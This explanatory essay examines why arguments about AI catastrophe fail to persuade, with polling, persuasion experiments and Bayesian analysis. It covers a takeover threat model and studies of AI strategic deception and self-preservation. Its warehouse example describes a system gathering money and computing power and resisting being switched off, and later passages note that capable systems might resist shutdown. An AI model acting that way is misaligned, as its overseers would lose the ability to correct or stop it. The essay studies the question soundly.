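# Why arguments about AI catastrophe fail to persuade, and which remedies fit which failures

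## What does it mean for an argument about AI catastrophe to fail?

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for well over a decade that one could happen, and they disagree about how likely it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest chance but think it deserves attention because of the stakes.

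Many people hear an argument about AI catastrophe and remain unconvinced, for different reasons. Some don't follow it. Others follow every step but find the conclusion too strange to take seriously. Some would rather not think about it, or stopped listening some time ago. Others have considered the argument and judged it weak, and they may be right. What helps one of these people may not help another. A simpler explanation, for example, won't persuade someone who already understood the argument.

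### The argument and the usual objections

The argument about AI catastrophe usually has four steps. Companies build AI systems that pursue goals. Those goals do not reliably match the ones the builders intended. The systems become capable enough to gain power. Humans lose control of them and cannot regain it.

Writers divide the argument for AI catastrophe differently. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses three parts, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses six premises, and the research group AI Impacts lists a version of the argument beside nine others for the same conclusion. The worry, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains it, is that a system might seek resources, continued operation and freedom of action because they help with many objectives. None of these versions requires a machine that hates people.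 It does not follow that every capable AI must seek these things.

The reason to expect goal-pursuing systems is largely commercial, since a customer can give one an objective and leave the planning to it. Grace objects that "goal-directed" covers a wide range. The dangerous extreme is a utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure and so has a use for nearly every resource. A household robot could be far less goal-directed, keeping the place tidy through a huge number of reflexes ("if in the hallway, move north") without ever looking for new ways to do it. Buyers may well prefer something nearer the robot, because a maximizer with slightly wrong instructions would cause them problems long before it caused a catastrophe. Companies have put far more agent-like products on the market since 2022, which weakens the objection. But part of it remains, because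 carrying out a long task is still different from maximizing.

An AI can end up with the wrong goals because its builders fail to specify what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces this failure to the difficulty of defining precisely what people find unacceptable in an AI's behavior. An AI can also learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* describes a harmless case in which researchers trained a model to evaluate algebraic expressions and ask for the value of any unknown variable, and the model kept asking questions even when nothing was unknown. The standard reply is that goals need only be close enough to what people want, though nobody knows how close that is. Grace points out that humans differ in their values too, and that image generators trained on photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, so a system that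 learns values from examples might also miss by only a little. She allows that the comparison breaks down if training can produce a system that merely pretends to share the values.

Power matters to the argument because it is useful for so many goals, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Svarc thinks this idea is too weak to support the argument. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, the best available plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) partly answers this objection by arguing that vast resources are better than moderate ones for open-ended goals, which no finite achievement can complete.

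Even powerful systems with bad goals might be containable. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually, along with countermeasures such as personal AI assistants that screen out manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter screens email. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, answers that people who fail once against an extinction-level threat get no second chance. Both men made their case on the same podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the podcast guests' reasoning and compare the optimists with the pessimists. On existential risk, about two thirds of the root disagreements concerned forecasts or causal mechanisms. Only 19% concerned present facts, although such facts made up nearly 39% of the premises, so looking things up would settle few of the disagreements.

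The probabilities of the steps also multiply. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with a 41% chance that all four hold. *The Proposition-Probability Model* (2002), a theory of how advertising persuades, similarly treats acceptance as a result of the probabilities a person attaches to the separate propositions in an argument. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities for one version of his premises about AI and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, though he warns readers not to put too much weight on the figure. It covers only this one route to catastrophe and excludes others, such as people misusing AI.

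### Persuasion as a chain

In 1969 the psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a sequence of steps. *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, Barry's history of such models in advertising, lists them as presentation, attention, comprehension, yielding (accepting the message), retention and behavior (acting on it). The probability of each step depends on the person having taken the one before. Uptake here means the part of this process that concerns belief, in which a person attends to an argument, understands it, judges it and changes a belief or not.

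McGuire later expanded the list to twelve steps, and The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* concludes that a campaign is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose 20% of an audience attends to a message, 90% of those people understand it, and half of those who understand accept it. Then 9% of the audience is persuaded. If everyone who attended understood, that figure would rise to 10%, whereas doubling the share who attend would raise it to 18%. The same feature of a message can also help at one step and hurt at another, as when a frightening opening gets more people to attend but makes them less likely to accept the argument.

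The chain is a simplification, and advertising researchers have disputed it for decades. Barry describes a 1966 review by Palda that found little evidence that people must become more aware of a product before they buy it. Barry also describes later models in which people act first and form their attitudes afterwards. But O'Brien's 1971 study of a panel of more than 600 housewives found that awareness came before attitude, and attitude before purchase. All of this work concerns shopping, so it is unclear how much of it applies to beliefs about human extinction.

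People can also be persuaded by an argument they don't understand. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, distinguish a central route, on which people scrutinize the arguments, from a peripheral route, on which they respond to a cue such as the speaker's attractiveness. Scrutiny requires both motivation and ability, so a listener who is bored or confused may not scrutinize the argument, but may still agree because they liked the speaker. Such agreement tends to fade sooner than agreement based on scrutiny, and it predicts behavior less well.

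### Four readers of one paragraph

Imagine four people who come across the following paragraph.

> A firm builds an AI system to run its warehouses and lets it act unsupervised for weeks. The firm cannot write down everything it cares about, so the system learns an aim slightly different from the right one. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any aim. A system that plans better than its supervisors may therefore acquire all three, and the supervisors may no longer be able to switch it off.

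Anna, a nurse, reads as far as "warehouses", decides this is one more article about AI at work, and turns the page. This is a boredom failure, in which a person gives the argument too little attention because it seems dull, repetitive or irrelevant to them. It breaks the chain at attention. Anna never took the argument in, so she has no opinion of it.

Ben reads to the end twice. He agrees that the system's aim might be slightly off but cannot see what that has to do with the off switch. In a complexity failure, the person is attentive but cannot follow how the premises lead to the conclusion, so the argument fails at comprehension. The sentence Ben needs, about money and computing power, is in the text he read, but speakers often leave such sentences out. Koçak and colleagues found a median of five premises in each line of reasoning on the podcast, and for 76% of the conclusions the speaker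 had left at least one premise unstated. Speakers left out about a third of the causal premises, which connect one step to the next.

Carla could explain the paragraph to Ben, but she dismisses it. In her experience, somebody restarts software when it crashes, and machines refuse to be turned off only in films. This is an unfamiliarity failure, in which a person understands the argument but does not accept its conclusion because it resembles nothing they know.

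David has two small children. He understands the last sentence, feels sick, and tells himself that these people always exaggerate. This is an aversion failure, in which a person avoids or discounts an argument because accepting it would be distressing. Here the argument fails at acceptance, as it did with Carla. A week later David sees a headline on the same subject and does not click on it. This time the failure is at exposure, because he never reads the argument.

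The fourfold division is an analytical tool, not an established psychological scale with a tested questionnaire. The categories also overlap, since someone can be confused and frightened at once, or bored because they are confused. Carla and David might give a pollster the same answer, so it takes specially designed tests to tell them apart. A fifth reader could show none of the four failures, but follow the paragraph calmly and reject it on the merits, or distrust whoever wrote it.

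*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives a longer list of obstacles. It sorts them by whether they hinder raising the subject, believing in the risk, understanding it, or acting on it. The obstacles to understanding correspond roughly to complexity, and include the field's jargon and the habit of imagining AIs as people. The obstacles to belief combine unfamiliarity (the world has never ended before) with aversion (nobody likes to think about their own death). The list omits boredom, but it includes the fear of ridicule that may keep a speaker quiet and the powerlessness a listener may feel once convinced.

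The larger difference is that PauseAI takes the danger as established, so it treats disbelief as an error that needs a psychological explanation. It says people who call the warnings a conspiracy or a cult do so mainly because those ideas are comforting. This may be true of David, but applying it to everyone treats every objection as a psychological symptom, including those of Grace and Svarc.

### Four things that success could mean

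When communicators say a message "worked", they may mean any of several things, and a message can achieve one without the others.

When people say an argument about AI catastrophe persuaded someone, they most often mean that the listener's probability of catastrophe rose, say from 5% to 15%. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll of about 570 Americans over four rounds, asked respondents for a probability of doom. Such numbers measure how far opinions moved, but not whether they moved in the right direction. Someone who began at 60% because of a film should perhaps give a lower number after a good explanation, yet a test that counts only increases would treat that as a failure.

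A better aim is calibrated belief, in which stated probabilities match how often such things turn out true, as far as the evidence allows. Weather forecasters can check their calibration, since it should rain on about three in ten of the days to which they give a 30% chance. Nobody can run that check on an event that would happen only once, and the people who offer probabilities for it have no long track record. According to AI Impacts, none of the usual expert groups has demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

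Confidence should also be in proportion to the evidence, even though the evidence isn't given as a percentage. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards the risk but the studies have serious limitations, many of them because researchers used artificial settings. This verdict is not a probability, so it would be wrong to report it as "unlikely". The studies also cover only systems available up to mid-2025.

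Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, which is separate from whether they believe it is real. A tenant who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% may still worry more about the rent, while her neighbor may lose sleep over AI despite putting the chance at 2%.

The neighbor may still do nothing if they lack efficacy, the belief that a response to a threat would work and that one can carry it out. Petty and Cacioppo recall that doubts about whether attitudes predict behavior made some psychologists in the early 1970s ready to abandon the concept of attitude. Later research specified conditions under which attitudes do predict behavior. But a campaign that raises people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe and then expects them to write to legislators still depends on several further steps between belief and action.

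### How far an argument should move anyone

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence ought to change a probability. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a listener puts AI catastrophe at 10%, the prior odds are 1:9. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies those odds by three, giving 3:9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

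Now suppose that the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1:9 and the listener should stay at 10%. Better prose doesn't change this. A gripping story about a machine that escapes its makers is just as easy to write in a world where no machine ever will, so the story is evidence only of the writer's talent. If it moves people anyway, the communicator has succeeded in raising their probability but made their beliefs less accurate.

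An argument often brings no new observation, but it can still be evidence if it shows listeners that their existing beliefs have a consequence they had not noticed. A clearer explanation would do this for Ben. Once he sees how the off switch comes into the argument, he may raise his estimate, or he may notice the same gap Svarc did and leave his estimate unchanged, and the explanation has succeeded in both cases. How strongly a good argument counts as evidence depends on how often equally good arguments turn out to be wrong. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* makes the sceptical point that very good theories have a mixed historical record, so a good theory of danger is enough to make the possibility worth considering but still has a decent chance of being wrong. If equally convincing arguments turn up almost as often for false claims as for true ones,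 the likelihood ratio is barely above 1.

Hearing an argument again does not change the ratio either. AI Impacts cautions that its ten arguments often do not rest on independent evidence. A listener who tripled the odds after each of three versions of the same argument would raise their probability from 10% to 75% on a single piece of evidence.

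## What do people already believe, and how far do arguments move them?

Most Americans already say that AI worries them, including as a threat to human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of adults in September 2026 were concerned that future AI systems could pose such a threat (38% very and 35% somewhat concerned). Only 11% were not concerned at all.

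Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the same month, and about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). This view was held by 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. Some 17% of all respondents were almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, while 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. In October, the polling center AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

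The percentages depend a lot on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views in all of them. But many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one, so the share who appear optimistic can be about a tenth or a third. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 52% were more concerned, and only 9% were more excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% said more good.

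How a survey recruits respondents also affects its results. Roser used only surveys with random samples and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

Answers to policy questions show the same sensitivity. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The slowdown option probably drew some people away from a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want slower development but not a halt.

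People can be very concerned about AI without having accepted, or even heard, the four-step argument about AI catastrophe. That argument is about autonomous systems, but a majority may worry mainly about people misusing AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

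### The warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to Landymore, he claimed the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. By September 15, the public broadcaster NPR had described a week of surging fear in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026).

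To find out whether the warnings changed opinion, a pollster would need to ask similar people the same question shortly before and after them. Several pollsters have repeated a question over the years. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked about concern and excitement over AI since 2021. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, and Semafor reports their results. YouGov (2025) asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and YouGov (2026) asked again the following spring.

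| Pollster | Answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Gallup and Bentley | AI does more harm than good | 31% in 2025 | Nearly 40% in May 2026 |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 | 45% in early April 2026 |
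| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |

Only the Quinnipiac question was asked both before and after the warnings, and the answers hardly changed. But the question is about daily life, and a person could become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse. The other three series end before September. In them, concern was already high before the researcher resigned, and it was still rising on two of the three measures. Pew's big increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public, and its figure has barely moved since.

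Comparing polls that asked different questions can make concern seem to change dramatically. In March, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). September's 73% doesn't show that concern fell, because that question was about a potential threat to human survival. Nor does it show that concern rose 28 points from the 45% YouGov found in April. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, which is a stronger claim than a potential threat to survival. It also used an opt-in panel and let people answer "not sure", which 18% did. Leaving those people out raises the April figure to about 54%, so the "not sure" option alone may account for a third of the gap.

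Two other reports do suggest an increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey conducted September 18–21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings in Britain. The warnings may well have contributed, but concern was already growing, so a higher figure in late September could also reflect that trend or other news.

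An average can also hide which groups changed their views. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

In September, 74% of people in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but only 26% of Politico's respondents thought those leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. This may be because people will believe a warning from someone they distrust if it seems to go against that person's interests.

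### Concern without priority

If most people are already concerned, a campaign to make them concerned can achieve little. For many of them, AI is a concern but not a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

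About 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues, while a quarter thought it likely but did not rank AI that high. So roughly one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Given the rounding, those rates are practically the same, so believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked it as a top issue.

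Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll partly supports this, since voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. Jain also compares the issue to abortion, where polls did not reveal how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If Jain is right, an incident would raise the issue's salience more than any argument would.

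There are other explanations. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might believe that no politician can prevent it, and so lack a sense of efficacy. Or they might have said "likely" without meaning much by it, because agreeing with a pollster commits them to nothing. The Argument also ran its poll three months before the September warnings, so AI may have risen in the rankings since then.

### Eleven arguments and a control

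Opinion polls show what people believe but not how they came to believe it. In 2024 AI Impacts tried to observe the effect of arguments directly. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or become substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

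One of the eleven was a control. It had the same introduction as the rest, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. A control like this shows how much people's answers change after they read something irrelevant.

In the main round of 500 people, 20% (about 100) raised their probability, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap between the two groups at least this wide would appear about one time in fifteen, so the evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate is weak.

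Respondents rated the music text the third most compelling of the eleven, and all eleven averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. The music text ranked third from last at moving people upward, so the real arguments may have had some effect that didn't show up in the ratings. But a communicator whose audience rated a text 2.8 for how compelling it was would learn almost nothing from that score.

Individual answers were just as hard to interpret. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability from 26% to zero. That could be a misunderstanding, a slip, or a considered judgment that the argument was good but the conclusion still wrong. The respondent's written comment doesn't make clear which.

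Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In an early version of the poll, each argument came with a list of objections. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If the 28 who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the objections, people raised their probabilities overall. The sample is small, but it suggests that the direction in which an argument moves people can depend on what is presented with it. A reader who commented on the results proposed following every objection with a reply. That might reverse the direction again, or it might cancel out the effect of merely seeing that objections exist.

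The arguments that raised readers' probabilities most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using very destructive tools or technology moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent raised them less. But if the 500 people were spread evenly across the arguments, each argument had only about 45 readers. Perhaps nine of those raised their probability and seven lowered it, so a few different answers could easily have changed the ranking.

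The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. A commenter pointed out that its text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to human extinction. The median respondent had started at 11%. It is sensible for someone who starts at 11% to lower their estimate a little after learning that experts say 5%.

### How the answer box changes the answer

The same poll shows how easily a stated probability can change with the answer format. AI Impacts had people type a number into a text box, drag a slider, or press a button for a range such as 5–25%.

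People who used the slider moved more in both directions, most likely because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place if you have forgotten where you left it. Someone who starts at 12% and lands on 14% counts as persuaded, although they may have been trying to give the same answer. People who used buttons moved about as often as people who typed a number, which surprised the pollsters. Buttons should make people move less, because each one covers a wide range and a person has to change their mind by quite a lot to leave it.

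Buttons also lowered the answers people gave before reading anything. Two of the buttons were for probabilities below 1% and from 1% to 5%, which may have made very low answers seem more acceptable. With a text box, a person who thinks "very unlikely" has to come up with a number and may settle on 10%.

This suggests that most people work out a probability of AI catastrophe when asked, rather than already having one in mind, and that their answer depends partly on what they believe and partly on the answer options. A figure such as "the public puts the risk at 11%" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the format. The choice of average matters too. In this poll the median answer was 11% but the mean was 24%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Changes are more informative than levels if the question and format stay the same, although the slider results show that even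 then some of the change is noise.

### An evening at Harvard

Arguments had a clearer effect at a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

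Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer for the probability of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because people chose among seven ranges, and moving from the 40–60% range to the next one raises the median by 20 points, even if only a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

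Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had heard about the subject before that day. One person had heard nothing, and the other 88 answered as follows.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

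The result for experts rests on two people and is reported as tentative. The overall pattern, that newcomers moved most, is stronger. A repeated argument adds no new evidence, so newcomers should move most, but they might also do so because they know fewer of the objections. People also reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might have decided they had known less beforehand than they thought, which would produce part of the pattern by itself.

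The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When asked about the same statement, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who come to an evening lecture on a book with that title are probably interested in its thesis, and some may be looking for reasons to believe it. Those who completed the second survey may also have been more interested than the 40 people who answered only the first.

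The starting estimates were also high. This audience's median was 50% before anyone had spoken, while AI researchers answering nearly the same question in a large 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares attribute the high estimates partly to who came and partly to their wording, which told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The answer format may also have contributed. The researchers in 2023 could type any number, but the Harvard audience chose from seven options. The lowest was everything under 5% and the middle one was "roughly a coin flip", which an undecided person might well choose.

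Social pressure is another possible cause of the change. The organizers asked people how high the risk was right after they had spent an hour listening to a speaker argue that it was high. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the pressure but does not remove it, because people can want to agree with a speaker even when no one will know how they answered.

Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study of how well the talk worked, which is a reason to be cautious about the study's interpretation. This does not make the figures wrong, and the study lists most of its own weaknesses. For example, the study reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for an upward shift in estimates. The ratio compares a hypothesis fitted to the results afterwards, in which 29 out of every 35 moves are upward, with one in which upward and downward moves are equally likely. No other assumption about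 the share of upward moves could have produced a higher ratio. The ratio is good evidence that answers rose, but it provides no evidence about why they rose.

The audience also became more confident. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, among people who had known only a little about the subject. Those who changed their probability also tended to report higher confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker would have the same effect on someone who had not examined the arguments at all. Hearing one advocate for an hour, even one who takes questions, is weak grounds for becoming more certain about something on which specialists disagree so widely.

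Objections reversed the effect in the AI Impacts poll but not at Harvard. One difference is that Soares was at Harvard to answer them, whereas the objections in the poll had no replies. This fits the suggestion that each objection should come with a reply, but it hardly tests that suggestion, because the audiences, the arguments and the time people spent on them also differed.

### What a comparison group adds

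The Harvard study measured people's answers to the same question before and after they heard a speaker. The weakness of this design is that something other than what the speaker said could have changed their answers. They had an hour to think about AI, they had already seen the question, and they may have guessed what the organizers hoped to find.

A randomized experiment deals with these problems by adding a comparison group and letting chance decide who goes into it. Suppose the organizers had tossed a coin for each of the 180 people who came, sent the heads to hear Soares, and sent the tails to another hall for a lecture on AI and music. Chance would have made the two groups similar on average in their interest in AI, their politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Both groups would have answered the same questions twice. The effect of the talk would then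 be a simple subtraction:

effect = average change in the group that heard the argument − average change in the comparison group

If the music group had risen by 4 points, only about 2 of the 6 points at Harvard would be due to the argument, but if it had not moved, all 6 would be. Without that group, we can't tell which is closer to the truth. The music text in the AI Impacts poll served as this kind of control, so the poll, though informal, showed a problem with the ratings that a larger poll without a control would not have shown.

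Randomization also has limits. If a study randomly assigns talks to people who chose to attend a lecture, its results may not apply to people who wouldn't attend one. Randomization also doesn't entirely remove the effect of wanting to please, because people who hear a talk about extinction can guess the hoped-for answer more easily than people who hear one about music. A survey taken the same evening can't show whether a change in belief lasts until the following month.

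A pollster couldn't have controlled who saw the news in September 2026, but could have run a small experiment that week by showing a random half of respondents the resigning researcher's accusation, showing the other half an unrelated story, and then asking everyone about human survival. Many respondents would already have seen the accusation on the news, so the difference between the two groups would probably understate its effect on someone hearing it for the first time.

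## When is it reasonable to stay unpersuaded?

Most people in the AI Impacts poll, and most of the audience at Harvard, gave the same probability of catastrophe after hearing an argument as before. This is poor evidence of a psychological failure, because people also keep their estimates when an argument is weak or when they had already taken it into account. To identify a failure, a communicator needs some further sign, such as a listener who cannot repeat the argument or who changes the subject whenever it comes up.

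Some skeptics know the subject well. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. They doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction, or thought the movement overrated the problem. Nine in ten had spent at least ten hours on the subject, and four in ten had spent at least 100. One thought the world was too chaotic for an AI to influence easily, since even weather models fail after a few days. Another expected that people would always check an AI's solution before carrying it out.

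Trötzmüller, who started out believing the risk was substantial, found some of the skeptics' arguments well reasoned. Other skeptics repeated objections that had already been refuted in texts they hadn't read. A few objections now look outdated, such as the claim that a computer will not answer a complex or nuanced question. People with a mistaken objection need a reply to it, which a livelier or less frightening version of the original argument won't provide.

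### Doubts about particular premises

Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, serious doubt about one step is enough to justify a low estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Grace raises several such doubts. For example, she questions whether AI systems will become more single-minded over time as they fix inconsistencies in their preferences. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences still run in a circle. She suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but she isn't sure. Nobody has measured how strongly inconsistency pushes a system towards maximizing, or how far in that direction it would have to go to become dangerous.

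Her other doubt is about how far ahead an AI's goals would reach. A chess player who only wants to win the current timed game has no reason to start raising money for chess research. Likewise, an AI has a reason to remake the world only if it cares enough about the distant future. People might train long-term goals into AI systems, or such goals might arise by accident, but anyone making the argument has to show that one of these will happen.

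Grace calls these problems gaps and accepts that someone may be able to fill them. She also describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered. In one of these worlds, companies that want AI systems without goals can easily build them, and training never unexpectedly produces a system that pursues goals. A skeptic who holds this doubt can therefore say what would change their mind.

Public critics of the argument often complain instead that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this complaint in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. The second is that if it does all this, it distracts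 from present harms such as misinformation and biased systems. Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that the talk causes the investment. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems.

The distraction argument is about what people ought to discuss, so even a sound version would give them a reason to discuss AI catastrophe less but no reason to think catastrophe unlikely.

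Swoboda and colleagues also examine an "Argument from Human Frailty", on which the danger comes from people rather than machines, and a "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", on which people will have chances to step in before a disaster. The first gives little reason to worry less, since misuse is one of the two routes to extinction that they distinguish. An AI might, for example, help someone design a pathogen. The second is stronger, because timely intervention would stop an AI with a bad goal from causing a catastrophe. The usual answer is that a capable system would resist being switched off. A skeptic can accept that and still doubt that any system will be capable enough to succeed, or single-minded enough to try.

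### Arguments one cannot check

A listener may find no fault in an argument and still have a good reason not to accept it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander then read other cranks, whose seemingly unanswerable cases contradicted one another, and concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. He now goes along with the professors, and if someone shows him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes sense but does not change his mind.

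Bayes' rule supports Alexander's policy of staying unpersuaded by arguments that sound equally convincing whether they are true or false, because such arguments are no evidence. The policy also protects people from swindlers and recruiters who can out-argue them. Alexander admits that people who follow it will never discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He is glad that a few people don't follow it, and he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects.

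Distrusting clever arguments and deferring to expert consensus works less well for AI than for Bronze Age history, because AI experts disagree widely about the risk. Even a reader who defers to the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% has no grounds for dismissing the risk altogether. The policy also applies only to arguments, so someone who follows it can still respond to demonstrations of what AI systems have done.

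### Four months of argument, then eight weeks

If skeptics and believers disagree because they have not understood each other, a long conversation should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and the rest were experts on particular threats. The organizers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' answers.

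Few of the experts and superforecasters changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The format may partly explain why so few were persuaded. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they mostly knew only by anonymous usernames, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

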